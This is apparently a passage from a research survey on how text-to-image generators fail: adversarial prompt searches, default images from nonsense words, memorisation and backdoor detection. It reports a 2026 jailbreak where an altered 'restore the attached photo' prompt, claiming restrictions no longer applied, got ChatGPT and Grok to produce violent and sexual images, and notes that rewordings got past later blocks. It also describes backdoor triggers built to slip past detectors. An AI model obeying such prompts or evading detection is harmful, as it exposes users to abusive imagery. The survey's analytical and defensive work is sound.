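Du and colleagues also tried several of their prompts on DALL·E 2 and Midjourney. They show examples that worked there but give no overall success rate. In their supplement, they report that the effect of inserting a word depended on its position in the prompt. In a description of clogs, replacing an early word with "pistol" produced a pistol, while replacing a later word left the clogs intact. In other prompts, the later position mattered more.

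### Searching prompts, tokens and noise

A search that maximises a classifier's error may end up fooling the classifier instead of the generator. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) presents SAGE, a system that addresses this by combining several classifiers, one of them trained on outlines so that it depends less on texture. In 40 trials, adding the outline classifier raised the share of real failures, as judged by people, from 32.5 to 77.5 per cent. All three earlier searches relied on an automatic score, which is a reason to doubt their rates as well.

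SAGE searches over ordinary text, tokens and starting noise. In the text search, a language model proposes words that could continue the prompt, and SAGE uses gradients to choose the most damaging ones. The token search adds one freely optimised vector to the prompt. Nobody can type such a vector, so the result shows a weakness in the model but not a usable prompt. The noise search adjusts the starting noise and leaves the text unchanged.

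The last search is hard because the gradient shrinks as it passes back through all the denoising steps. SAGE, the method Liu and colleagues developed, adds a shortcut from the starting noise to an intermediate step during the search and removes it before making the final image. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, only 12.7 per cent of the noise samples that SAGE found looked unlike ordinary random noise, compared with 75.0 per cent for a standard gradient attack. Most of SAGE's samples could therefore have come from an ordinary random seed.

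The table gives the success rates according to human judges, averaged over repeated searches on 20 kinds of object.

| Generator | Noise | Added vector | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 80.7% | 87.5% | 59.8% |
| DeepFloyd | 74.6% | 84.2% | 52.1% |
| GLIDE | 88.9% | 88.0% | 70.7% |

A text search counted as successful if more than 10 per cent of 100 images failed. That threshold is low for a weak generator, because even without a search, GLIDE failed in 50.5 per cent of images from the plainest possible prompts for five fragile categories, compared with 9.2 per cent for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The average failure rate of the successful prompts is more convincing, at 67.5 per cent for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 60.4 per cent for DeepFloyd.

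Some of the damaging text was natural language that an ordinary user could easily write. A request for a cat and a fish usually gave good pictures, but when the prompt described the two animals fighting, 97 per cent of the images had no cat. When the prompt described a cat chasing a dog, the cat was missing from 66 per cent.

DeepFloyd, which encodes text with a version of T5 instead of CLIP, coped better with relations between words, but the text search still succeeded about half the time. With prompts about difficult actions, the CLIP-based models tended to produce attractive pictures that lacked one of the animals. In 33.2 per cent of DeepFloyd's images, nothing was missing but the animals looked strange or distorted. SAGE's results therefore concern content and, in these cases, quality. DeepFloyd differs from the CLIP-based models in more than its encoder, so we can't attribute the whole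 difference to T5.

### Why some swaps work in only one direction

Turning a fish in an aquarium into a turtle is easy, and turning the turtle into a fish is nearly impossible. Shahgir, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*, found many such cases in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They wrote 100 pairs of sentences that differed in one noun and searched for five-token suffixes that would make the generator draw the second sentence from the first. The score was

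S(x) = cos( H(target), H(x) ) − cos( H(original), H(x) )

where H is the sequence of CLIP vectors for a whole prompt and x is the original sentence with its suffix. The search used gradients to shortlist tokens, tested 512 combinations at each of 100 steps, and kept the best. A suffix succeeded if at least three of five images matched the target sentence according to a vision-language model, so this too is a measure of content. The model's verdict on whether an attack had worked agreed with a majority of human judges 86 per cent of the time.

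On average, 26.4 per cent of the suffixes worked, but the success rate varied greatly with the subjects and the direction of the exchange. Suffixes turned a horse swimming in a lake into a swan in nine attempts out of ten, but never turned a swan into a horse. A man and a woman reading in a library were about equally easy to exchange in both directions, with success rates of 70 and 50 per cent. A dragon and a knight beside a treasure chest couldn't be exchanged in either direction.

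Shahgir and colleagues found almost no correlation between the naturalness of a target sentence and the search's success (r = 0.05), although they had first suspected that natural sentences would be easier targets. They measured naturalness by how predictable a sentence is to a language model. A fish in an aquarium is more predictable than a turtle, for example, but the search succeeded much more often with the turtle.

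A better predictor is what the generator draws when the noun is missing. Shahgir and colleagues replaced the noun with a blank, as in "a ___ swimming in an aquarium", and compared the embedding of this incomplete sentence with those of the two full ones:

Δ = dist( target, blank ) − dist( original, blank )

If Δ is negative, the target is closer than the original to the model's default for that setting. (The formula in the paper uses the symbol that means similarity elsewhere, but the explanation and results only make sense if it means distance here.) The success rate averaged 40 per cent when Δ was negative and 12 per cent when it was positive. It was also higher when the generator could reliably draw the target from a plain prompt. The table combines the two predictors and adds a larger set of about 1,000 pairs, built automatically from photo captions.

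| Plain requests for the target succeed | Target closer to the default | Success, handwritten pairs | Success, caption pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% of the time | Yes | 60.0% | 34.9% |
| At least 90% of the time | No | 17.1% | 21.3% |
| Less often | Yes | 17.4% | 12.9% |
| Less often | No | 4.7% | 8.7% |

This is a useful rule of thumb, but the correlation between Δ and success is only −0.39, which accounts for about 15 per cent of the variance. Nobody knows why the default in an aquarium is a turtle. The search and the predictor also use the same embeddings, so Δ may partly measure how easy it is to raise the score.

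The suffixes often contained the target's name, or a synonym if the researchers banned the name. Many of the attacked prompts therefore mentioned both animals, so the experiment partly measured which of the two the generator is more likely to draw. The asymmetry resembles the peafowl that replaced the mountain, but the two studies explain their results differently. Shahgir and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the generator's defaults, while Du and colleagues attribute the peafowl result to the speed of generation. Both explanations could be true if subjects close to the default also form faster, but neither study tested that.

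### Newer attacks on older generators

CAHS-Attack, the method of Xia and colleagues, needs CLIP but no gradients. A genetic algorithm first changes three characters inside the prompt. A tree search then adds a three-character suffix, testing many continuations of each partial suffix before extending the promising ones. Both stages search for changes that make the prompt's embedding as unlike the original's as possible. The attack was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4 using CLIP score, which measures content, and FID, which reflects both content and quality. On short prompts, it lowered the CLIP score from 0.279 to 0.149 and raised FID from 18.5 to 118.9. On long prompts, the CLIP score fell from 0.318 to 0.253 and FID rose from 18.0 to 79.3.

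These effects are much larger than those of the four earlier attacks in the same comparison, but the earlier attacks may not have run properly. On long prompts, all four had a lower FID than unedited prompts, as if they had improved the pictures. The table gives ATM an FID of 16.3, while Du and colleagues, who developed ATM, reported 29.65. The size of CAHS-Attack's lead is therefore uncertain.

Another experiment in the paper resembles the random-string baseline. Xia and colleagues kept the three changed characters but replaced the searched suffix with a fixed, meaningless one. On short prompts, FID was 65.6 with no suffix, 110.8 with the fixed suffix and 118.9 with the searched suffix, so about 85 per cent of the increase came from adding any suffix at all. The CLIP score fell from 0.163 with no suffix to 0.160 with the fixed suffix and 0.149 with the searched one, so the search contributed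 most of the further change in content. It seems that a meaningless suffix is enough to degrade the images, at least by FID, but that a search is needed to move them further from the request.

Xia and colleagues conclude that Stable Diffusion's fragility comes mainly from CLIP. They may be right, but they tested only one generator, and SAGE's success against DeepFloyd, which uses a language-model encoder, suggests that such an encoder doesn't solve the problem on its own.

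*Misalignment Attack on Text-to-Image Models via Text Embedding Optimization and Inversion* (Du, Liu and Zhou, 2025) reverses the problem by fixing a target image and searching for a mismatched text that produces a similar one. Its gradient search, TEOI, requires full access to the model. Averaged across Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, TEOI found texts that produced an image sufficiently similar to a target photograph from the COCO collection on the first try in 57.9 per cent of cases, and within four tries in 77.2 per cent. The similarity score covers the whole image, so a high score could reflect a match in subject, arrangement or both.

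Even the attacks from 2025 used generators from 2022 and 2023. None of the studies in this section reports a success rate for a generator that rewrites prompts or reads them with a recent vision-language model. A sentence about a cat fighting a fish contains nothing for a rewriter to correct, so attacks with natural wording seem more likely to work on such systems than suffixes of stray characters. A gradient search would also need gradients through the rewriter, which are difficult to get if the company keeps it private. A black-box search wouldn't need them, but testing 5,000 prompts with five images each means generating 25,000 images for a single target.

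### Does a missing subject mean a changed structure?

None of these studies reports where the objects were, how much of the frame they covered, or how much was empty. A reader might still try to infer something about structure from the content results, by assuming that a picture without its subject must look very different.

The salmon example shows that this can be wrong. The attack succeeded by a classifier's standard, because the picture no longer shows a fish. But the feather has the fish's outline, so measuring position and area might show hardly any change.

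SAGE's noise search produced images with an object's usual background but without the object. The drop in object count from one to zero is a structural change by definition, but it only restates that the object is missing. The background might be arranged exactly as before.

With the mountain and the peafowl, the structure very probably changed, since a mountain tends to fill the width of the frame and a bird doesn't. To isolate the attack's effect on structure, one would have to compare the attacked images with images from a benign prompt that describes what they show. Suppose that mountains cover 60 per cent of the frame on average, the peafowl in the attacked images cover 25 per cent, and a plain request for a peafowl gives 28 per cent. The attack has then reduced the area of the subject by 35 percentage points, but we would expect 32 of those from the change of subject alone.

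Looking only at successful attacks also gives a biased sample. If a string pushed a recognisable cat into the corner and left the rest of the frame empty, a search based on a classifier would score the string as a failure and discard it. These searches may have passed over many prompts that change an image's structure.

It wouldn't be hard to search for structure directly. The framework of Maus and colleagues accepts any score computed from an image, so an object detector could replace the classifier, with higher scores for prompts that move the subject sideways while it remains recognisable. The main danger would be mistaking chance variation for an effect. If the subject's horizontal position has a standard deviation of 0.08 of the frame's width across seeds, the average over five images has a standard error of 0.036. If the search tried 5,000 prompts that had no effect at all, with fresh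 noise for each, the highest-scoring one would appear to move the subject by about 0.13 of the frame's width. Testing the best 50 prompts again on 250 new images each would take another 12,500 images, half as many as the search itself, and would expose nearly all such false positives.

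## Prompts the model cannot interpret

A user can get a picture that has little to do with the text without using a search algorithm, for example by entering an invented name or by asking the system to restore a photograph that was never attached. In both cases the system lacks something it needs to follow the request, but it returns an image anyway.

### Why there is always an image

A generator like Stable Diffusion can process any string, including invented words. The tokeniser splits a word such as "Greagoft" into shorter pieces, and the remaining steps run as they would for "horse". The result looks like a picture because the network has learned to make only pictures, and no step can return an error message.

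The network can work without text because its developers blanked out some of the captions in training. If a nonsense word barely affects the noise prediction, the picture will be close to one made with no prompt. For example, if the network predicts 0.100 for one cell of the grid without the text and 0.101 with it, guidance at the usual strength of 7.5 gives 0.1075, which is still close to the prediction without text. The seed and the generator's general tendencies then determine most of the picture.

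A nonsense word can also have a strong effect by accident. If its pieces resemble those of a real word, the two predictions may differ as much as they would for "horse", and guidance will amplify the difference equally. The generator then produces a clear picture of something the user did not request. In a commercial product, a rewriter or chatbot may turn the unclear request into a definite description before it reaches the generator.

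*An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* explains the gap-filling by comparing a generator's internal space to a landscape. Familiar concepts are hills, and the paper suggests that default images come from the plains between them. The researchers couldn't test this because they had no access to Midjourney's model or training data. They also couldn't rule out that Midjourney rewrites prompts.

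### Ten recurring images

The same researchers first looked for prompts that trigger default images. Random characters, emojis and abstract phrases often did, while e-mail addresses and words with several meanings seldom did. The researchers set the first group aside because people rarely type such things when they want a coherent picture. They settled on 130 prompts that someone might plausibly use and that seemed rare in training data, judging rarity with a search tool that covers 5.8 billion captioned images.

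| Category | Prompts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommon names | 20 | Shelan Creswell, Kaithis Vornex |
| Corrupted words | 20 | Greagoft, Shuttastfr |
| Web addresses | 20 | www.quora.com |
| Finnish and Tagalog words | 40 | hevonen (horse), gubat (forest) |
| Glitch tokens, which cause erratic behaviour in some language models | 10 | PsyNetMessage |
| Syllables and abbreviations | 20 | bcd, fsde |

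They ran each prompt once in Midjourney 6.1, always with the same seed. Midjourney returns four pictures per run, so this gave 520 images. Two of the researchers sorted the images by eye and agreed on ten that recurred across different prompts. One was the woman with a bird in place of a hat, whom they named "Lady-Birdhead". People, birds, clouds, trees and flowers were common motifs, often merged into one figure. A single prompt could produce several of these default images.

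The number ten depends on the judgement of two people, who worked together and used no similarity score. Two pictures may also match simply because their prompts share some text, since all the web addresses begin with "www." and all 20 corrupted words begin with "Grea" or "Shutta". Matches between categories are better evidence, because "Greagoft" and a Tagalog word have hardly anything in common, and the study did find the same default images in several categories.

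### What changes a default image

The researchers followed this with five small tests, again judging the pictures by eye and without reporting counts.

When the researchers changed the seed, the same prompt gave different default images. These shared some motifs, but the researchers say one might not connect them with each other. They conclude that a fixed seed is the best way to produce default images. Part of the recurrence must therefore come from the starting noise shared by all 130 prompts. This fits Ban and colleagues' finding that some noise samples put an object in almost the same place whatever the prompt.

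The text must also have had some effect. Midjourney presumably derives four noise patterns from the seed, one for each picture in a run, so if the noise alone determined the pictures, every prompt would have returned the same four. The researchers found ten recurring pictures.

The researchers also added style phrases such as "oil on canvas" to "kinkku", a Finnish word that triggers default images. These phrases changed the look of the picture but not its motif. When the researchers put the trigger words into longer prompts, the familiar words determined the picture and the default images disappeared. Default images therefore seem to be mainly a problem of short prompts, and adding "Greagoft" to the astronaut prompt would probably not produce Lady-Birdhead. The word could still spoil the picture, as a meaningless suffix did in tests of CAHS-Attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

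Two trigger words together still reliably gave default images, but a prompt made of all 20 words from one set rarely did. It's unclear why. The 20 words may contain enough accidental associations to steer the generator toward other images, or they may produce default images of their own that the researchers hadn't catalogued. In the last test, which compared versions of Midjourney, 6.0 and 6.1 gave very similar default images for the same prompt, while 5.1 and 5.2 gave more surreal ones with similar motifs.

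### Do users mind?

In an online survey, 48 people rated four pictures from 1 (strongly dissatisfied) to 7 (strongly satisfied). Each picture appeared with a prompt. For two of the pictures, the researchers had secretly replaced part of the prompt with a nonsense word before generating the image, to simulate a generator failing to recognise a user's word.

| Picture | Mean satisfaction |
|---|---|
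| "Raven" replaced before generation | 4.9 |
| "Leaves and flowers" replaced before generation | 2.6 |
| Made from the prompt shown | 4.6 |
| Default image | 2.4 |

The picture made without the word "raven" scored slightly higher than the one that matched its prompt. According to the study, the higher-scoring picture looked almost as if a raven could be there. People apparently object to a visible mismatch and may never notice that a word had no effect. Each condition had only one picture, so some of the differences may come from the pictures themselves. The study reports two significant differences, but their exact significance levels are doubtful because the test was meant for separate groups and the same 48 people rated all four pictures.

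### Searching 757,728 images

To see whether default images occur in everyday use, the researchers collected 6,302,304 prompts from four Midjourney channels on the chat service Discord. They removed exact duplicates and prompts longer than 25 characters, which left 189,432 prompts from July 2022 to March 2025. Each prompt had produced four images, 757,728 in total.

The researchers computed a CLIP embedding for every image and compared all pairs of images from the same major version of Midjourney, about 15 billion pairs for version 3 alone. A clustering algorithm then merged the most similar images into groups, and similar groups into larger ones, until the distance between groups (1 minus the cosine similarity) exceeded 0.1. The researchers kept groups of at least three images and merged groups whose average embeddings had a similarity of 0.9.

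Many of the resulting clusters were unremarkable, since people who ask for dogs get pictures of dogs. The researchers therefore removed clusters whose prompts resembled each other, starting with those that shared words. For each cluster they computed

L = max over w of freq(w) / M

where M is the number of prompts in the cluster and freq(w) is the number that contain the word w. They discarded the cluster if L was 0.5 or more. If three prompts out of five contain "dog", L is 0.6 and the cluster goes. A cluster with only two prompts always goes too, because every word in it appears in at least half of the prompts. A surviving cluster must therefore come from at least three different prompts.

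This filter misses prompts such as "labrador" and "dog", which have related meanings but no word in common. To catch these, the researchers embedded each prompt with a second language model and discarded any cluster whose prompts had an average similarity above 0.3.

The filters left 4,715 clusters containing 36,243 images in total, or about 4.8 per cent of the collection. Half of the clusters had five images or fewer, and the largest had 100. Recurring motifs included a person climbing an endless staircase, a town on a floating island, and portraits of what seems to be the same person. Older versions of Midjourney tended to produce simple or abstract default images, while newer ones tended to produce intricate scenes. The prompts that triggered these images included fantasy names, domain names, typos and poetic paradoxes, so real users do write prompts like those in the smaller experiment.

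The study warns against reading 4.8 per cent as the overall frequency of default images on Midjourney. The researchers chose the thresholds after looking at the results of more than 100 trial runs, and other thresholds would give a different figure. The filters can also remove genuine default clusters or keep false ones. As written, the word filter counts words like "the", so it would remove a genuine default cluster if half of its prompts contained such a word. The meaning filter could keep a cluster of ordinary dog images whose prompts contain the word "dog" in several languages, if its language model fails to recognise translations. That matters because less than half of the prompts were in English.

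Unrelated prompts can also produce similar images when the model has not failed to interpret either one. "My cousin Anna" and "Monday morning" might both reasonably produce a portrait of a young woman. The study therefore seems right to call its clusters only "potential" default images. Running the same procedure on prompts that Midjourney clearly handles well would show how many clusters arise without any nonsense words.

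None of the ten images from the smaller experiment appeared in the large collection. The researchers attribute this to the seeds, which were fixed in the experiment but are mostly random in everyday use. The versions also differ, since the ten images came from version 6.1, which accounts for only 7 per cent of the collection, while versions 1 to 4 account for more than half. With random seeds, the images also seem to form thousands of small groups rather than converge on a handful of pictures.

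The collection stops at version 6.1 because version 7 tailors its output to each user. The study predicts that default images will become rarer as generators learn more words. It also says that prompt rewriting in some commercial systems already helps mask or vary default images, which makes them harder to detect. It doesn't test either claim, so it remains unknown how often current generators produce default images.

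### Made-up words with a meaning

Some nonsense words have the opposite effect and produce a definite subject. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, claimed that OpenAI's generator DALL·E 2 had developed a vocabulary of its own. They asked it for pictures containing text, which it rendered as gibberish, and then used the gibberish as new prompts. A subtitled picture of two farmers talking about vegetables contained "Vicootes", which produced vegetables when used as a prompt, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais", which produced birds. Gibberish from a picture of two whales talking about food produced seafood.

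The strings could also work inside sentences. When Daras and Dimakis put "eating" between the bird phrase and a phrase that seemed to mean bugs, some of the pictures showed birds eating bugs. But the bug phrase produced bugs in only about half of the images and mostly other animals in the rest. Even the bird phrase, which they considered much more robust, sometimes produced flying insects when they added a style. Much of the gibberish produced random pictures, and finding strings that worked took a lot of trial and error. The published examples are therefore the successes of an informal search and don't show that DALL·E 2's gibberish usually means anything.

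Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, suggests that the birds may result from how CLIP's tokeniser splits "Apoploe". It produces pieces that also begin "Apodidae" and "Ploceidae", the Latin names of two bird families, and the generator may have associated those pieces with birds through captions that contain the names. Millière says this could explain some or all of the effect, but he didn't test it on this phrase. One test would be to replace the opening pieces with others and check whether the birds disappear.

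He did show that people can build such words deliberately. "Uccoisegeljaros" combines parts of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds, and DALL·E 2 produced images of birds from it. "Voiscellpajaraux", which cuts the words at other points, also worked. The parts therefore don't have to match the tokeniser's pieces, so the encoder must tolerate some variation in how a word is split.

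Other words worked because they broadly resembled real ones. "Woldenbüchel" produced what looked like a German or Austrian village, and "vacyloraxin" produced medicines. It seems wrong to call these results failures, because many people would guess the same meanings from the words' form, even though the words have no established meaning.

The meanings sometimes differed between generators. "Farpapmaripterling", built from words for butterfly, gave butterflies in DALL·E 2 but mushrooms in DALL·E mini, a smaller and unrelated model. "Voiscellpajaraux" gave houses in DALL·E mini, perhaps because it looks French. Millière shows sample pictures but no success rates, and both generators are older than current systems. The results are useful mainly as evidence that a string can have a fairly stable meaning that nobody intended when training the model.

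### A photograph that nobody attached

In the spring of 2026, a prompt spread on the social network X that asked ChatGPT to restore an attached photo when no photo was attached. ChatGPT often produced a picture anyway. In early June, Gangwar (2026) reported in *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* that Google's Gemini did the same, and that both chatbots offered generic apologies when questioned about the results.

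The prompt is easy to understand, but it refers to something that doesn't exist, so it contains an instruction for what to do with the picture and almost no description of what the picture should show.

Mindgard, a British company that tests AI security, began examining the prompt in early May. According to Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, changing a word or two was enough to turn the uncanny pictures into scenes of torture and sexual abuse. Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026), which summarises the BBC's report, names the model as GPT-5.4. It quotes Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, calling the prompt "a perfectly innocent-looking instruction".

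That description leaves out part of the altered prompt. According to Mindgard's own account, the prompt named no subject but included a statement that ChatGPT's restrictions no longer applied. That statement hints at the kinds of content that restrictions usually prohibit. The most violent images therefore came from a missing photograph combined with a hint, so they don't show what a missing photograph produces on its own.

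Reports disagree about the pictures the original prompt produced. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT found generating disturbing images from a simple prompt* reports Mindgard as saying that many were highly sexualised, whereas Mindgard's later account calls them uncanny and says the alteration made them objectionable. Mindgard doesn't report how many attempts it made or how many harmless pictures it got, so the frequency of either result is unknown.

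The altered prompt also worked on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. Axios reviewed the prompt and confirmed that it never explicitly asked for sexual or violent content (*Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, 2026). Mindgard says that ChatGPT's pictures resembled crime-scene photographs or amateur footage, while Grok's looked more like horror films and studio photography. So far this difference rests on Mindgard's impression of the pictures it saw, but if it holds up over many attempts, it would suggest that each system fills in what the prompt leaves unspecified in its own way.

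OpenAI attributed part of the problem to prompts that mention an attached image when there is none. The Indian Express reports that the company is working on having ChatGPT ask for the missing file. OpenAI also said it had added safeguards against this type of prompt. Nairametrics reports that Mindgard alerted OpenAI in May and received an automated reply. It also reports that an early attempt to block the prompt was easy to get around, and that OpenAI took further action only after the BBC contacted it. In July, Mindgard said that small changes to the prompt's wording still worked.

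Asking for the file addresses the cause that OpenAI identified, whatever words the user chooses, while blocking particular wordings leaves the underlying behaviour in place. The Midjourney study similarly recommends that generators ask for clarification when they can't interpret part of a prompt.

Nobody has established why the pictures were so disturbing. Jim Nightingale, the Mindgard researcher who found the problem, thinks they reflect the training data and have ties to real images. A generator must have learned something about injuries and nudity to draw them, but it can combine elements that never appeared together in training, so a picture of a crime scene doesn't prove that the data contained one like it. The training data alone also can't explain why these scenes appeared instead of ordinary family portraits, which are surely far more common among photographs that people want to restore.

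The hint about restrictions is a more direct explanation for the altered prompt. For the original prompt, the chatbot may have invented a description of a damaged old photograph and passed it to the image generator, which then followed the description faithfully. In that case, the generator never received an uninterpretable prompt. A record of the text the chatbot sent would show whether this happened, but OpenAI hasn't released one.

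### One regime or several?

A regime is a recurring pattern of output or internal activity that a group of prompts shares and that is distinguishable from ordinary generation. The cases above respond differently to changes in the prompt, so they may not all belong to a single regime in which the generator relies on whatever else is available when the text is uninformative.

| Pattern | Same prompt, new seed | Unrelated prompts | What brings back the expected picture |
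|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse onto a few images | Different images with some shared motifs | Often the same image, at least with a fixed seed | Adding familiar words |
| Stable but unintended meaning | Usually the same subject | Different subjects | Replacing the made-up word |
| Missing reference | Not measured | Not measured | Supplying the picture |

Energy distance could distinguish the first two patterns. The test would generate a few hundred images for each of several unrelated nonsense words, using the same set of seeds. If the words lead to a collapse, the distances between their sets of images should be close to zero and well below the distances between ordinary prompts. If each word has its own meaning, the distances should be large. The 20 corrupted words from the Midjourney study would be a poor choice for this test, because ten words that begin with "Grea" could give similar pictures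 under either explanation.

On present evidence, there are at least two mechanisms and probably three. Some nonsense words reliably produce a particular subject, such as birds, while others have no such effect and leave the seed to determine the picture. A prompt made entirely of familiar words can also cause trouble if the training data contains no matching photograph. Stable meanings may not count as a regime, because the birds from "Apoploe vesrreaitais" are ordinary pictures of birds and only their connection to the text is unusual.

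None of this work measured the layout of the images. CLIP compares content better than layout, so even the Midjourney clusters might contain similar women in different positions. With an invented word, there is also no intended image to measure a shift from. The Finnish and Tagalog words are more useful, because someone who types "hevonen" wants a horse. A study could compare images from "hevonen" with images from "horse" in position, area and empty space. If "hevonen" gave close-up portraits of women, the study would also need images from a plain request for such a portrait, as with the peafowl.

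## How to recognise an unusual regime without keyword lists

A prompt's wording is a poor predictor of whether it will make an image generator behave unusually. "Greagoft" looks suspicious but may produce only a stock portrait, while a plain sentence about a cat fighting a fish produces an image without the cat. Instead of checking the words, one can measure what the model does with the prompt, either inside the network or in the finished images.

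### What counts as evidence

To show that there is a regime, a researcher has to find the same pattern across different seeds and differently worded prompts, and find that it is absent from images made with benign prompts. One odd image may be due to its seed, and even twenty odd images from one prompt may be due to something particular to that prompt. The test should use prompts other than those in which the researcher first noticed the pattern.

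A single regime can produce different pictures. Midjourney's default images changed with the seed, but they could still belong to one regime if the text hardly influenced the noise prediction in every case.

Memorisation is a well-known regime. When a picture appears many times in the training data, some prompts make the generator reproduce it, either exactly or as a template whose colours and style vary. Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, ran 48 prompts known to produce templates through DeepFloyd IF, with three seeds each. Of the 144 images, 56 matched a known template (18, 17 and 21 for the three seeds). Sixteen ordinary prompts, with one image each, produced no matches. This control set is small, but if ordinary prompts matched templates just as often, the chance of seeing no match in 16 images would be less than 1 in 2,000. The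 48 prompts fall into 11 groups that share reference pictures, so different prompts can lead to the same template. Prompts in a group may also share words, so a stricter test would use reworded prompts.

A word list checks only the text of a prompt. It doesn't change the seed, compare prompts or check benign controls. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Midjourney banned prompts containing "Afghan" to stop the model from recreating a copyrighted photograph of an Afghan girl, but that other prompts still recreated it. Such a ban also blocks unrelated prompts, like one for a picture of an Afghan hound.

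### How hard the text pulls

To apply guidance, the sampler already computes two noise predictions at every step, one with the prompt and one without. Wen and colleagues use the average size of the gap between them to detect memorised images:

d = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖ ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ) ‖

Here T is the number of denoising steps. The seed usually influences an image's layout, but a memorised prompt produces the same picture whatever the seed. The text must therefore be affecting the image unusually strongly, so d should be large.

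They tested this on Stable Diffusion 1 with 500 memorised prompts and 2,000 controls. The controls were split equally among LAION captions, COCO captions, prompts from the gallery Lexica.art, and random strings. They measured the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen memorised prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With only the first step of generating one image, the AUC was 0.960, and a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of controls caught 76.0 per cent of the memorised prompts. With four images and the first ten steps, a threshold that wrongly flagged the same share of controls caught 98.2 per cent.

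Joo and colleagues got weaker results when they measured the first-step gap again on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The AUC was 0.902, and a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of ordinary prompts caught only 51.8 per cent of the memorised ones. Different controls may explain part of the drop. Memorised prompts that failed to produce copies in the new test don't seem to be the cause, because even at a looser threshold, which flagged 5 per cent of ordinary prompts, the detector missed about 45 per cent of the cases where the image closely resembled the training picture.

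They also showed that the size of the gap isn't the main cause of copying. They altered the model's attention to reduce copying, which changed both the size and the direction of the gap, and then tested each change separately. The unaltered model averaged 0.547 on a score for similarity to the training picture. Changing only the size lowered this to 0.499, while changing only the direction lowered it to 0.343. A large gap is therefore more a symptom of copying than a cause, and some prompts may have one without copying anything.

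The strength of the symptom also depends on the sampler. *Broken Memories* (2026) reports that the PNDM sampler accumulates the instability of memorised prompts over several steps, which makes some detectors more sensitive. A threshold set for one sampler may therefore be wrong for another. *Broken Memories* tested detection on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, and *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (2026) used versions 1.4 and 2.0, so neither shows how well the gap works in a recent commercial generator.

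An unusually small gap may also be informative, because it means the text had little effect. Schouten and colleagues used small gaps to find failed attempts to paint objects into photographs. Joo and colleagues also measured the gap for 500 prompts they call "alignment-failure" prompts. The gap separated memorised prompts from these with an AUC of 0.949, higher than when it separated memorised prompts from ordinary ones. This suggests that alignment-failure prompts tend to have smaller gaps than ordinary prompts.

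Joo and colleagues also computed how evenly the model's attention was spread over the words of each prompt, and correlated this with the size of the gap. After controlling for prompt length, the correlation was −0.44 for ordinary prompts, −0.55 for alignment failures and +0.25 for memorised prompts. The change of sign suggests that memorised prompts share an internal pattern that neither measurement shows alone. But these correlations describe groups of 500 prompts and don't provide a way to classify a single prompt.

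### Attention under a backdoor trigger

A backdoor is a regime that someone has planted. The attacker fine-tunes a generator so that a chosen word or character, the trigger, makes it produce a chosen picture, and then shares the altered model online. Backdoors are convenient for research because the experimenter knows exactly which prompts belong to the regime.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, looked at where in the image each word receives attention. In an ordinary picture of an astronaut on a horse, the map for "horse" is strongest around the horse, and the map for "astronaut" has a different shape. With a trigger in the prompt, the maps for all the words take on much the same structure. A simple measure of this is

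F = (1/L) · Σᵢ ‖ Mᵢ − M̄ ‖

where Mᵢ is the map for token i, averaged over 50 denoising steps, M̄ is the mean of all the maps, and L is the number of tokens. If every map is identical, F is 0. Wang and colleagues treat a prompt as backdoored if F is below 2.5. They also trained a classifier on the covariance of the maps, which preserves more detail about how they vary together.

The test used versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 altered by two attacks. Rickrolling changes the text encoder, and its triggers are lookalike characters, such as an "o" from another alphabet. Villan Diffusion changes the image network, and its triggers include ordinary words like "kitty". The test set had 3,000 backdoored prompts, with triggers that hadn't appeared in training, and 3,000 benign prompts written by real users. Precision is the share of alarms that were right, and recall is the share of backdoored prompts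 that the method caught.

| Attack | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | F | 92.5% | 97.8% |
| Rickrolling | Covariance | 96.6% | 85.8% |
| Villan Diffusion | F | 66.1% | 95.8% |
| Villan Diffusion | Covariance | 80.2% | 95.0% |

The whole test set contained equal numbers of benign and backdoored prompts. If the same was true for each attack, F's precision of 66.1 per cent means that it wrongly flagged about half of the benign prompts in the models altered by Villan Diffusion.

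Later attacks have weakened the method further. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) reports that detectors that examine each prompt get substantially worse against stealthy attacks with implicit triggers. The paper proposes scaling the attention and observing how the model responds. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) instead follows attention from step to step, whereas T2IShield averages it over all the steps. Similar attention maps are therefore a sign of only some backdoor triggers, and an attacker who knows what a detector checks for can design a trigger that avoids it.

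It is also unclear whether the method would detect strings found by search algorithms. A backdoor trigger dominates the other words because someone trained the model that way. An unmodified model has had no such training on a suffix found by search, so the suffix might work without making the maps alike.

Wang and colleagues follow each alarm with a second test that compares only images. They split the prompt in half, generate an image from each half, and keep a half whose image closely resembles the original, repeating until a single token remains. If neither half reproduces the image, they treat the alarm as false. In a test on 1,000 backdoored and 1,000 benign prompts, this procedure had an F1 score of 0.86, a measure that combines precision and recall.

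This halving test gives much stronger evidence than an odd attention map, because it shows that a particular token produces the picture in different contexts. But it misses effects that depend on several words together. "Cat" and "fish" cause no problem separately, so the test would wrongly mark the sentence about the fight as a false alarm.

### Predictions that don't settle

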